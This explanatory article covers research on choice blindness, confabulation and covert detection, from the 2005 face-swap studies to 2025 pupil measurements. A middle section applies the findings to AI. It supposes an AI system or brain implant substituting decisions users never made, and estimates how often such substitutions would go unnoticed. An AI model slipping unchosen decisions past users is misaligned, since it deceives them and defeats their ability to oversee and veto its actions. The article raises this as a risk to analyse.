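# Choice blindness and illusory authorship of decisions

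## What are choice blindness and illusory authorship?

Choice blindness is the tendency to accept, and often to justify, an option one did not choose when someone presents it as one's own choice. Lars Hall and Petter Johansson, cognitive scientists at Lund University in Sweden, demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs. A man looked at portraits of two young women and pointed to the one he found more attractive. The experimenter laid both pictures face down, used sleight of hand to pass him the picture of the other woman, and asked why he had picked it. The man did not object. He called her radiant, said he would rather have approached her in a bar than the other woman, and said he liked her earrings. The woman he had chosen wore no earrings, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*.

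The earrings cannot explain his choice, because the woman he chose was not wearing any. Psychologists call such an answer a confabulation, which is a reason or account that a person gives sincerely but that cannot be the true one. A swap is the covert replacement of a person's choice with another option, and a swap trial is an experimental trial that contains one.

People can detect a swap at different moments. Concurrent detection means saying that something is wrong at the time of the swap. Retrospective detection means reporting or identifying the swap only when asked afterwards. Covert detection means noticing the swap when it happens but not reporting it, perhaps out of politeness. An observer can't tell covert detection from blindness, and researchers still dispute how much apparent blindness is covert detection. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about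 telling more than we can know*, put detection in the 2005 experiment at no more than 26% of swaps, counting what participants said both at the time and in an interview afterwards.

Illusory authorship is the wider notion of mistaking oneself for the source of an action, decision or text that someone or something else produced. The man with the photograph is one example. Others are the people in psychologist Daniel Wegner's studies who felt they had willed a movement that another person made. Their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action or its outcome, misled them. According to the comparator model, an influential account of this feeling, people feel that an act is their own when its outcome matches what their brain predicted. For example, someone who flips a light switch expects light. If a person in the next room turns on the same lamp at the same instant, the prediction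 still comes true, and the first person may feel they turned on the lamp even though they didn't.

### Three judgements about a decision

"This is what I chose" is a judgement of memory, "I did this" is a judgement of agency, and "I stand by this" is a judgement of endorsement, which means accepting a decision as one's own on reflection. The three nearly always agree in ordinary life, so people seldom have reason to tell them apart.

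A person can misremember what they chose, wrongly believe they carried out an action, or endorse something they would reject on reflection. Each error can occur without the other two, and any two can occur without the third. Suppose Tomas buys his sister a birthday card, choosing a picture of a boat over a picture of a bird, but the shop assistant wraps the bird by mistake. At home he takes it for the card he chose, signs it and posts it, and when he later learns of the mix-up he is still glad he sent it. Only his memory of the choice was wrong. Now suppose the assistant wraps the right card, and Tomas remembers his choice correctly and remains happy with it, but he believes he posted the card when his wife did. In this case only his judgement of agency is wrong. In a third case, he chooses the boat, posts it himself and is pleased with it, though a minute's thought would remind him that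 his sister has been terrified of water since childhood. His memory and sense of agency are correct, but his endorsement would not survive reflection.

### The older doubt about introspection

Both lines of research grow out of a doubt about whether people can observe their own reasons at all. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people who explain a choice often rely on a theory, usually one they have never put into words, about what would plausibly produce such a choice, rather than looking inward and finding its cause. On this view, an explanation tends to be correct when the real cause is conspicuous and is the sort of thing people expect to matter, but only because the theory happens to fit the case, much as an outsider's guess might.

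Their best-known evidence came about by accident. Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in shops, hoping to influence people's judgements through the smell of the clothes. The smell had no effect, but the position of the items did. Fifty-two passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers hold off from the first things they see in favour of later ones. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as though they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

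Such a denial is not strong evidence because, as Nisbett and Wilson pointed out, a shopper may half suspect the truth and not want to look silly. They also conceded that position may have been one of several causes, so a shopper who named a different cause was not necessarily wrong.

In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. They cut a description of the messy crib from some of the copies, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage. Even so, 86% of those who had read the description said that it had added to the effect. The other students then read the description and predicted its effect, and their predictions nearly matched those reports. Since students who only imagined the effect gave much the same answer, the reports probably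 did not come from the experience of reading the passage. Nisbett and Wilson again acknowledged that the students might have been telling the experimenters what they seemed to want to hear.

Philosophers still argue over what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics mistake the psychological causes of a decision for the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper may have no idea that the stockings' position influenced her, yet still know that she felt each pair, hesitated between two and settled on one. This seems fair. The study is evidence that people are poor at identifying what influences them, but not that they are wrong about what they decided.

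Choice blindness bears on that further question, and Hall and Johansson designed the experiments partly to revive a stalled debate. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed comparing people's explanations with observers' guesses, to see whether the people knew anything the observers didn't. By the late 1980s that method had produced only inconclusive results. According to Johansson and colleagues, the underlying problem was that nobody could say what a genuine introspective report should look like, so nobody could identify a false one. A swap provides a standard because the experimenter knows which face the person chose, so an explanation of why they chose the other one cannot be an accurate report of that choice.

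### How a decision can pass through an AI

A coupled human-AI system is a person and an AI so closely linked that decisions regularly involve both. Most of the evidence about choice blindness and illusory authorship comes from people whom experimenters deliberately misled, often using tools no more advanced than a trick card. Applying these findings to AI is therefore an inference, except where researchers ran the experiment with an AI.

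When an AI recommends a restaurant or a treatment and leaves the person to pick, it puts at risk their source memory, which is memory of where an idea or text came from rather than of its content. A month later, the person may remember the restaurant but think it was their own idea. A suggestion can also shape a choice before it is made, as when magicians "force" a card by holding it nearest to the spectator's fingers at the right moment. Scientific American describes a study by neuroscientists in Buenos Aires and Alicante in which people felt just as free about forced choices as about the ones they had really made. Nothing is swapped in a forced choice, because the person does choose the card, though someone else has arranged for them to choose it.

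An AI agent, software that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, might book a trip for someone after one line of instruction. The traveller sets the goal, but the agent chooses the airline, the time and the hotel, and the traveller may see only the confirmation. If the traveller then says "I booked a trip", that is true in the sense that they asked for the trip, but doubtful if it means they made those choices.

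An AI can finish a person's text message or draft a whole letter from their short note. All three judgements can then go wrong at once. The sender may forget which sentences they wrote, feel that they wrote them all, and come to stand by an opinion they did not hold until the AI phrased it.

Finally, an AI can decode a person's brain signals. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, where they pick up the activity of nearby neurons. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking of where he wants it to go. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance contrasts this with the chat windows and agents through which other people use AI. He explains the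 title as Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. The implant he describes is much more modest, because it sends Arbaugh's intentions to a computer but does not put decisions into his brain.

### The proposal to merge people with AI

Some technologists hope that brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a computer, will keep people in charge as AI grows more capable. In an interview with Chinese state television, which the financial news site 每经网 reported on 23 September in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), Musk said that people put out at most about 100 bits of information per second, while computers exchange trillions. Even a friendly AI that wanted to serve people, he said, would find talking to them like a person talking to a tree. He argued that any technology that speeds up human communication would therefore improve the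 alignment between people and machines, meaning how well the machines' conduct fits what people want. 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), a weaker source because a user of the platform uploaded it, describes Neuralink's ultimate goal as a symbiosis that would remove the danger AI poses to society. It also reports that Musk admitted present devices fall far short of the data rate he has in mind.

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has put money and effort behind a similar idea through Merge Labs, a company he helped to found. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported in January that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. OpenAI has also invested in the company. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) calls brain-computer interfaces a "human-centered" way to interact with AI and gives Merge Labs'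 mission as maximizing human "ability, agency, and experience". That mission concerns what users will be able to do, which is a milder promise than keeping AI under control.

Musk does not present the merger as a guarantee either. He was much gloomier in a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to the summary in a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk thinks it is unworkable as engineering for humans to control everything once machines far surpass them, and expects a superintelligence to watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve. His latest dated statement comes from a podcast by the magazine Tablet on 1 December 2026, which the same site translated a day later in an article whose headline begins with the same words, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Musk said there that digital intelligence will still need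 people as its last safety backstop, even if technology greatly raises human brainpower. His reason was that humanity is resilient as a species, while nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. He was not talking about a user approving or rejecting what an implant proposes.

The argument from speed has some force, because people cannot correct an AI if they cannot follow what it is doing, and a few typed words leave a lot to guesswork. A faster channel would let people spell out what they want and object sooner. But it would keep them in control only if they noticed and vetoed decisions that were not theirs, and Musk does not state this assumption in his remarks on bandwidth. Arbaugh can easily tell when his cursor goes wrong, because he knows where he wanted it to go and can see where it went. This would be harder with a future interface that also sent judgements into the brain, such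 as which of two applicants to hire. A user who had not already made up their mind would have nothing to compare the judgement with. Even a user who had might not notice a change, since the man with the photograph missed one moments after choosing, with the wrong picture in his hand.

Defenders of the premise could reply that a person need not catch every substitution. If each swap had an independent 26% chance of being noticed, a system that made ten of them would escape notice only about one time in twenty. But some people may catch most swaps while others catch none, in which case the system would escape notice more often. The 26% also includes swaps detected only in the interview afterwards, which would be too late for a veto. Asking users whether a decision had been their own would not help much either, since someone who had missed the substitution might sincerely say yes and give reasons.

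## What happened when researchers swapped people's choices?

A 2005 experiment with portraits set the pattern for most later work. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues recruited 120 people, 70 of them women, and told them the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Participants looked at 15 pairs of black-and-white portraits of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter asked them to explain six of these choices. Participants knew they would be asked to explain some choices, but not which ones.

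### The card trick

In three of those six trials, always the seventh, tenth and fourteenth in the series, the experimenter swapped the pictures. He had hidden a second card showing the other woman's face behind each portrait. When the participant pointed, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table, while his sleeve covered the card the participant had chosen. The pictures were out of sight for about two seconds before the participant picked up the wrong one.

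The researchers varied viewing time and the similarity of the swapped faces between groups. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Half of them saw swaps between fairly similar faces, and the other half saw swaps between dissimilar ones. Independent judges had rated the pairs from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), and the two sets averaged 5.7 and 3.4. The pairs swapped for one half of the participants served as unswapped pairs for the other half, so if people had given vaguer reasons after swaps, the faces themselves could not have explained the difference.

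Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. The team excluded them, which left 118 people and 354 swaps to analyse.

### How many swaps people caught

Participants detected 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. The team counted any sign that a participant had noticed a problem as concurrent detection, including a remark that something had gone wrong with the choice. Even participants who had unlimited time to compare dissimilar faces caught no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. Participants detected more swaps with unlimited time than with a fixed limit, but they did no better with five seconds than with two. The similarity of the faces and the participants' age and sex made no significant difference.

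The interview afterwards began with broad questions, such as whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd, and became more specific. The interviewer then explained the trick and asked whether the participant had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes went through their pictures and picked out the ones they thought were wrong. A correct pick counted as a detection even if the person had also picked unswapped pictures. These detections raised the total to the 26% mentioned earlier, so about half of all detected swaps were identified only in the interview.

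The team made this rule generous to include people who had felt too awkward to speak up. If they had stopped after asking whether anything was odd, they would have recorded only one retrospective detection. But the rule can also count people who noticed nothing, because someone who has just learned of a trick may sincerely come to believe they half noticed it, and may then pick the right picture by luck. So the 26% could be too high or too low.

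Before revealing the trick, the interviewer described it as an imaginary experiment to everyone who had not voiced suspicion and asked whether they would notice such a switch. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. The researchers called this "choice blindness blindness" and cited it as a reason to doubt that people had noticed the swaps and stayed silent. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents pupil measurements as evidence of covert detection.

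### Why the first detection changes the count

Someone who has caught one swap is likely to watch for the next. To measure how often unsuspecting people notice, Johansson and colleagues also calculated the detection rate excluding all trials after each person's first detection. This rate was significantly lower than the rate across all trials.

Suppose ten people each have three of their choices swapped. Eight notice nothing, while the other two catch the first swap, become suspicious, and catch the next two as well. Counting every swap gives six detections in 30, or 20%. Excluding the swaps that come after a person's first detection gives two in 26, or about 8%. Both figures are correct, but neither directly shows that two people in ten noticed a swap.

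The correction also skews the rate towards unobservant people, because those who never notice a swap contribute all their trials, while those who notice early contribute only one or two. The corrected rate would therefore fall below the raw rate even if nobody became suspicious, as long as some people were better at noticing than others. The drop is consistent with the researchers' explanation but does not prove it.

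An earlier version on a computer screen shows how much the choice of measure matters. The 22 participants saw five swaps each and detected 32% of them, or 20% after the correction, but 13 of the 22 caught at least one.

The corrected figure applies to relaxed people who had no reason to expect a trick. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been told to look for them.

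### The reasons people gave

The researchers recorded and transcribed the participants' explanations. They expected participants to give shorter, vaguer, less emotional and less certain explanations for choices they had not made. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored each one from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. They also noted laughter, verb tense, and whether the participant could not give a reason.

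None of these measures distinguished swapped choices from real ones. Explanations averaged 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, not a significant difference. The scores for emotion, detail and certainty all averaged slightly above 3, the middle of the scale, so the lack of a difference was not due to everyone being equally bored. The one difference the raters found was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though they did so in only 5% of explanations.

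The raters then compared people's statements with the two faces, looking for features that only one of the women had. The researchers accepted a match only when all the raters agreed.

Some explanations, like the one about the earrings, named a feature found only on the rejected face. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman, for example, might give the woman's dark hair as her reason. These explanations are the clearest evidence of confabulation in the experiment, but they don't show that the same participants make up reasons when nobody has tricked them. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and played along out of politeness, which wouldn't be confabulation.

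Other explanations still described the original face. A participant holding a picture of a solemn woman might say that he chose her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues called this an unquestionable case of truthful report. It does prove that he remembered something about the face he had chosen, but not that the smile decided his choice, so it doesn't resolve Nisbett and Wilson's doubt. These explanations also suggest that forgetting can't account for every missed swap, since the man remembered a smile and apparently did not notice that the face in front of him wasn't smiling.

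Many explanations fitted both women. "She has a nice face" could describe either, so the researchers could only guess whether a participant was remembering the woman they chose or describing the one in the swapped picture. They could not sort explanations of real choices this way at all, because the picture the participant had chosen was also the one they were holding. The experiment therefore can't show how many everyday explanations are confabulated.

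### Looking harder for a difference

Raters may miss things, so in 2006 Johansson and colleagues analysed a new set of explanations word by word. Eighty people chose between 15 pairs of faces, with four seconds for each pair, and detected 27.5% of the swaps. The experimenter encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute, by nodding and asking "what else?", in case confabulation was easier to detect in longer answers. This produced 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones.

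The researchers compared how people explained their real choices and the swapped ones, counting hedges such as "perhaps" and "I suppose", pauses longer than half a second, pronouns, nouns and adjectives. They also looked for signs of lying from earlier research, such as using "I" less often, reasoning that liars and confabulators both talk about something that never happened. They found only two small differences, both in the longer answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%.

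Neither difference appeared when the team ran the same counts on the 2005 recordings, and neither remained statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because anyone who tries more than 30 measures will probably find a few differences by chance. The extra positive words might reflect a real preference for the chosen face, but the researchers pointed out that this preference could have affected what people said during a minute of talking, even if they had no memory of their original reasons.

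Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and Johansson and colleagues admitted that their argument broke this textbook rule. They defended it by saying that they had expected huge differences, not subtle ones. They also said their methods could detect differences, since the same word counts showed more than twenty significant ones between men's and women's explanations. This makes a large difference between explanations of real and swapped choices unlikely, at least in the words people used. There could still be a small difference, or one that word counts can't capture.

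The similarity has two possible explanations. One is that people make up their reasons on the spot whether or not anyone has swapped the pictures. The researchers called this the radical reading, which treats confabulation as the norm and requires proof that a report is truthful. The other is that people consult a memory of their choice when they have the right picture and describe the picture in front of them when they have the wrong one, but both methods produce the same sort of sentence, such as "She has lovely eyes." The second explanation is less dramatic and fits the word counts equally well.

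### Jam and tea in a supermarket

In a commentary on the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard of University College London objected that the experiments with faces tested a choice people care little about, which of two strangers is more attractive. They argued that a participant who receives the wrong picture can either accept that something has gone wrong or make up a reason, and that making up a reason is easier when little is at stake. They asked for a test with decisions that mattered, such as moral ones.

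The Lund team replied by pointing to an experiment in a shop, a more natural setting, though jam is not a moral issue. For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a stand in a Lund supermarket and posed as consultants checking the quality of the jam and tea. They tested 180 shoppers aged 16 to 80 but later excluded three because of recording problems.

The trick relied on two jars, each with a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle. One jar held the first jam at the top and the second at the bottom, and the other jar held them the other way round. A shopper tasted from the first jar and rated the jam. While putting the jar back on the table, an experimenter secretly turned it upside down, and he did the same with the second jar. The shopper then said which jam was better, tasted it "again" and explained the choice, but the spoonful now came from the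 jam they had rejected. The tea test worked the same way, except that shoppers smelled the tea.

Each shopper compared one pair of jams and one pair of teas. The experimenters swapped the shopper's choice in only one of the two comparisons, so nobody could become suspicious after one swap and then catch another.

Shoppers detected 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps at the time, and reported another 6.2% and 6.9% afterwards. Hall and colleagues also counted cases in which a shopper said the second taste was stronger, weaker or sweeter than the first but did not realise it was a different jam or tea. These cases brought the totals to 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea.

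The shoppers who remarked on a change in taste fell between noticing the swap and missing it. They sensed a difference but assumed the same jam tasted different the second time, which in ordinary life would usually be the right explanation. Someone might make the same mistake if their coffee tasted bitter and they never suspected that they had picked up a colleague's cup.

For both jam and tea, shoppers detected swaps more often with the most dissimilar pair than with the most similar one. But even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or teas smelling of mango and the aniseed drink Pernod, they caught no more than a fifth of the swaps at the time and fewer than half by any measure. They were also more likely to detect a jam swap when they had rated the two samples further apart, but this was not the case for tea. Promising people the product they chose did not make them more likely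 to notice a swap.

Hall and colleagues asked shoppers how easy it was to tell the samples apart. Those who missed the swap gave much the same answers as those whose samples weren't swapped, and the average across both groups was 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea, where 10 meant very easy. This is good evidence that the samples seemed different to people, although it measures their belief that they could tell them apart. A blind test of whether they could match a spoonful to the right jar would have been a stronger check on whether they missed the swap because they couldn't taste the difference.

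The researchers also considered whether shoppers had noticed the swaps and kept quiet. They argued that nobody is embarrassed to say that a second spoonful tastes different. They also argued that explaining the trick before asking shoppers directly whether they had noticed it should have encouraged people to say they had, even if they hadn't. Shoppers who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers who had no swap. Those who had noticed but kept quiet might have been expected to give lower ratings, though politeness could have influenced their ratings too.

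### Touch, voices and screens

In *Haptic choice blindness*, Steenfeldt-Kristensen and Thornton (2013) had 40 people handle pairs of everyday objects, such as keys, padlocks and spoons, for ten seconds inside a box that hid the objects from view. When a participant took their hands out to say which object they preferred, the researcher swapped the two using a silent turntable. The participant then explained their choice while feeling the object they had rejected.

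Participants detected 13 of 60 swaps (22%) between similar objects, which is close to the result with faces, and 42 of 60 (70%) between dissimilar objects. Only 18 of those 42 detections came at the time, and the other 24 came later, some perhaps not until researchers explained the trick. Of the 20 people who handled similar objects, 11 never noticed a swap, compared with two of the 20 who handled dissimilar ones.

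The low figure for similar objects would mean little if the objects felt identical. To check, the researchers asked 12 other people to tell the similar pairs from pairs of identical objects, and nine of them recognised every pair that differed.

The effect of similarity conflicts with the 2005 result, in which swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to catch. Steenfeldt-Kristensen and Thornton could not say whether the difference came from touch itself, longer handling, or the use of solid objects instead of flat pictures. Jam and tea also showed an effect of similarity, so the face result now looks like the exception and is weak support for the idea that people miss swaps however different the options are.

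The result for voices fell between these extremes. In *Theoretical and legal issues related to choice blindness for voices* (2013), a hundred people listened to pairs of voices and decided which sounded more sympathetic or more criminal. They then heard the voice they had rejected, presented as their choice, and matched it to a face. Nineteen per cent noticed the swap at the time and another 10% afterwards, and detection did not depend on which trait they had judged. Because participants matched voices to faces, the study concerns detection and adds little about how people justify a choice.

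Researchers can swap choices on a computer without sleight of hand. Before the 2005 experiment, the Lund team had people choose between two abstract patterns by moving a cursor to the one they liked. As the cursor passed a coloured square, the screen flashed for a twentieth of a second and the patterns changed places. Twenty people detected 19% of the swaps. In a version with men's faces, 18 people detected 37%, or 29% after the correction for earlier detections. The researchers tracked the eyes of the second group and found that they had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing, so looking elsewhere did not explain the missed swaps.

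Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2008) reported in *From change blindness to choice blindness* that people who chose between patterns or faces on a screen often remembered the swapped-in picture as their own choice in a later memory test. Newer versions of the experiment collect less speech. In *The right face at the wrong place*, for example, participants drag a cursor to a face and then pick their reason from a list of features. The list makes answers easy to compare, but it would hide the slips that made the spoken reasons informative, such as praise for a smile on a face that isn't smiling.

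The Lund laboratory's overview, *Choice Blindness*, also lists versions with gambles for money, a mock online shop, moral judgements and voting intentions. The basic finding does not depend on one card trick or one sense, though the detection rate varies with the materials. A figure such as 26% describes one set of faces and one way of counting.

### What the researchers claimed, and what they did not

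Johansson and colleagues' two main claims in 2005 were that people may fail to notice a radical change in the outcome of their choice, and that normal people may confabulate when they explain a choice. Both claims are about what can happen. The second rests on explanations in which participants named features of the wrong face, and these are enough to support it if at least some of those participants were sincere.

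Many theories of action, like the comparator model, hold that the brain checks the outcome of an act against what the person intended. Such a check should catch a swap. In his doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness*, Johansson (2006) suggested that there may often be no detailed intention to check against. Something in the brain leads the person to point at one face, but it need not record what they wanted and why. On this view, which he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the person sees themselves point, receives a picture and reasonably concludes that it must be the one they wanted.

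Johansson did not claim to have proved this. He wrote that it would be silly to say the experiments refute the rival view, that intentions are real and definite states in the brain. The 2005 paper also says that the experiment warrants no conclusions about the mechanism. Its supplement lists several possible explanations from research on change blindness, the failure to see a change in a scene when something briefly hides the moment of change. People may never have taken in the faces properly, they may have forgotten the first face, the second face may have overwritten the first in memory, or they may have remembered both and never compared them.

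The researchers also did not claim that all explanations are confabulated. When Moore and Haggard wrote that choice blindness suggests that our introspections are confabulatory, the Lund team replied that its results suggested only that introspections about some forms of decisions may sometimes be confabulatory. Moore and Haggard also distinguished being wrong about why one acted from being wrong about whether one acted. The man with the wrong photograph was right that he had pointed at a face.

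The experiments could not show how far choice blindness extends to decisions that people care about. Hall and colleagues granted that anyone would notice if they left their own wedding with a stranger. They argued only that many decisions between that extreme and choosing a jam remained to be studied.

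## Do people fail to notice a swap, or do they keep quiet?

Counting objections misses people who notice a swap but say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025, Pablo Grassi, Lena Hoeppe, Emre Baytimur and Andreas Bartels measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and tested afterwards whether participants could point out the swaps. They concluded that people often notice a swap and keep quiet, and that earlier researchers had overestimated choice blindness.

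### Photographs on a screen

In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs for three seconds each and pressed a key to choose the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. On 16 of the trials, the computer then showed them a picture for five seconds and they explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of those, it was the picture they had rejected. Nobody had told them to check whether the picture was the one they had chosen.

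Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56%) when they happened. The researchers then explained the manipulation, showed participants all 30 pairs on a sheet in a different order, and asked them to mark the swapped ones. Participants identified 277 swaps (84%). Lucky guesses cannot explain this result, because participants marked between seven and eight pairs on average and got nearly seven right, compared with about two expected by chance.

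Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, but they did as well on the sheet as everyone else. Participants had clearly let 138 swaps pass, and they identified 115 of these afterwards. The other 23, 7% of all swaps, were neither reported at the time nor identified later.

### The reasons people gave for silence

Grassi and colleagues asked those who had kept quiet to choose their reasons from a list. Nine of the ten who never spoke up had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of the others who answered had reported some swaps but not all, because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the experiment had gone wrong. Some people's spoken explanations suggested indifference between the pictures. One said the two pictures were very similar and the decision had been 50:50, which would make it easy to accept either.

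One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps and said something like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for the picture anyway, assuming the task required it. The exclamation would probably have counted as a detection under the 2005 rule.

Eight of the ten participants who said nothing about the swap reported that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Grassi and colleagues call this confabulation, but those who knew that the picture was wrong were only pretending.

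All these answers may be unreliable because they are explanations that people gave afterwards for their own behaviour, the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. Someone who had felt only slight doubt might have ticked "part of the experiment" because it sounded sensible once they knew about the swaps.

### What the memory test can prove

The memory test came after the debriefing, which allows another explanation for the high score. Suppose a participant chooses a photograph of a lake and then, without noticing anything wrong, explains why she likes a photograph of a forest. Later she learns that the computer swapped some pictures, and she sees the lake and the forest side by side. She remembers preferring the lake but talking about the forest, so she works out during the test that the pair was swapped and marks it correctly. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that inferences like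 this may affect what people report afterwards.

This objection doesn't apply to what participants said before the debriefing. The researchers first asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special, and 30 of the 41 people brought up the swaps themselves, including at least three who had never objected during the experiment. Some people also revealed during the experiment that they had noticed an earlier swap and said nothing. At the second swap, for example, one person said that this was the second time the computer had shown a picture they had not selected.

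Covert detection happens, and it was probably common with these photographs. The memory test alone cannot show how common, because it may also count people who had the right memory but did not use it at the time.

An earlier French experiment gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick with 30 students and swapped three choices for each. After two of the swaps, the experimenter asked, as usual, why the student had chosen that face. After the other, he gave the picture back face down and began a guided interview lasting 17 to 45 minutes.

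The interviewer asked the student to return in memory to the moment of choosing, to see the two pictures again, and to describe what they had looked at first and what happened next. He never asked "why", and when the student drifted into general explanations, he led them back to the moment of choosing. The student turned the picture over only at the end.

Students detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after a guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) after the usual question. These counts include detections made after the experimenter explained the trick. Students caught far fewer swaps as soon as they saw the wrong picture, but the difference was still large, with eight of 25 (32%) caught after an interview and five of 48 (10%) without one.

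The students did not know which choices would lead to an interview, so they could not have made a special effort to memorise those faces. They also spent no longer on those choices. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that the memory of a choice does not fade within seconds, but that people don't call it up when someone hands them a picture and asks for reasons.

There are two reasons for caution. The interviewer had swapped the cards himself, so he knew which pictures were wrong. Petitmengin and colleagues replied that he never suggested anything about the faces, which they could check in the recordings, but he could still have shown by his manner that he expected something. The interview may also have strengthened the memory, not just retrieved it, since a student who has described a woman's fringe for half an hour is better prepared to notice that it is missing. Even so, politeness does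 not easily explain the result. The students had the same experimenter and the same reasons to be tactful in both conditions, but they objected to the wrong picture three times as often after an interview.

### Grey faces

Grassi and colleagues' second experiment used faces, as most earlier studies had. Twenty-three people chose between grey photographs of women with neutral expressions, again with eight swaps each. They reported 110 of the 184 swaps (60%) at the time, slightly more than in the first experiment. They clearly let 68 swaps pass and identified only 20 of these afterwards, leaving 48 (26% of all swaps) that they neither reported nor later identified.

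These numbers suggest that people missed most of the swaps they didn't report, but the memory test worked badly for faces. Participants identified only about 53% of the swaps they had reported earlier in the session, so failing to mark a pair does not show that they had missed the swap. They also wrongly marked about 9% of the unswapped pairs.

A rough correction is possible if we assume that people who silently noticed a swap remembered it as well as those who spoke up, and that people who missed a swap marked it only as often as they marked an unswapped pair. Then 32 silently noticed swaps would give about 17 correct marks and the other 36 would give about three more by luck, matching the 20 that the researchers observed. People would therefore have noticed nearly half of the swaps they did not report. The true figure could be higher, because saying something aloud probably helps people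 remember it, or lower, because some participants may have worked out the answer afterwards.

Grassi and colleagues combined the two experiments and estimated that 65.5% of all unreported swaps were covert detections. The rate was 83% for photographs and 29% for faces, so the combined figure depends on the proportion of each. Their other main figure, that up to 80% of participants detected swaps covertly, comes from the first experiment and counts everyone who left at least one swap unreported, even people who reported most of them.

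The second experiment also casts doubt on the opening question in the 2005 interview, whether anything had seemed odd. When the Tübingen team asked a similar question before the debriefing, only 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps, although all but one of the 23 participants had objected aloud to at least one. A person can evidently complain about a wrong picture and soon afterwards not mention it as something special. The 2005 team would have recorded a single detection from such broad questions, so that result is weak evidence that everyone else had noticed nothing.

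### What pupils reveal

Pupils widen with surprise and also with mental effort. *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome* (De Gee, Correa and colleagues, 2021) linked wider pupils to surprise at the outcome of one's own choice. Grassi and colleagues therefore reasoned that participants who noticed a swap would have wider pupils, whether or not they reported it.

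The researchers had usable pupil recordings from 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second. In both, participants' pupils were wider on average when they saw a swapped picture than when they saw the one they had chosen, whether or not they reported the swap. Using pupil size alone, the researchers correctly classified 65.5% of trials in the first experiment as swapped or unswapped, when guessing would have got about half right. When they tried to separate reported swaps from unreported ones in the same way, they did no better than guessing.

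This is good evidence that participants' brains registered many unreported swaps, but weaker evidence that participants were aware of them. The researchers had expected pupils to be no wider than usual after swaps that people had truly missed, meaning those they neither reported nor identified later. The first experiment had only 16 such trials, from 11 people, too few to settle the matter. In the second, pupils widened on these trials too. They widened less than on swaps people identified only afterwards, but not detectably less than on swaps people reported at once.

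The participants may have noticed these swaps, said nothing and then forgotten them. This is quite possible with faces, given how poor the memory test was. Alternatively, pupils may widen at a mismatch that people aren't aware of, in which case wide pupils don't prove covert detection.

Researchers in Lund had already used pupil measurements to argue against the idea that participants merely do what they think the experimenter wants. *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) describes a study he carried out with Johansson, Hall and others. Seventy-six people chose between faces on a screen, with eight swaps in 36 trials. After seeing the supposed choice, they picked the facial feature that had mattered most to them, or selected an option saying that they preferred the other face. They detected 59% of the swaps. When they detected a swap, their pupils were wider,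 they responded faster and they looked less at the face than when they missed one. Pärnamets argued that if people who accepted the wrong face had noticed the swap as clearly as those who objected, their eyes should have behaved in the same way.

However, deciding to object may be exciting in itself, so some of the extra widening could come from preparing to contradict the computer rather than from noticing the swap.

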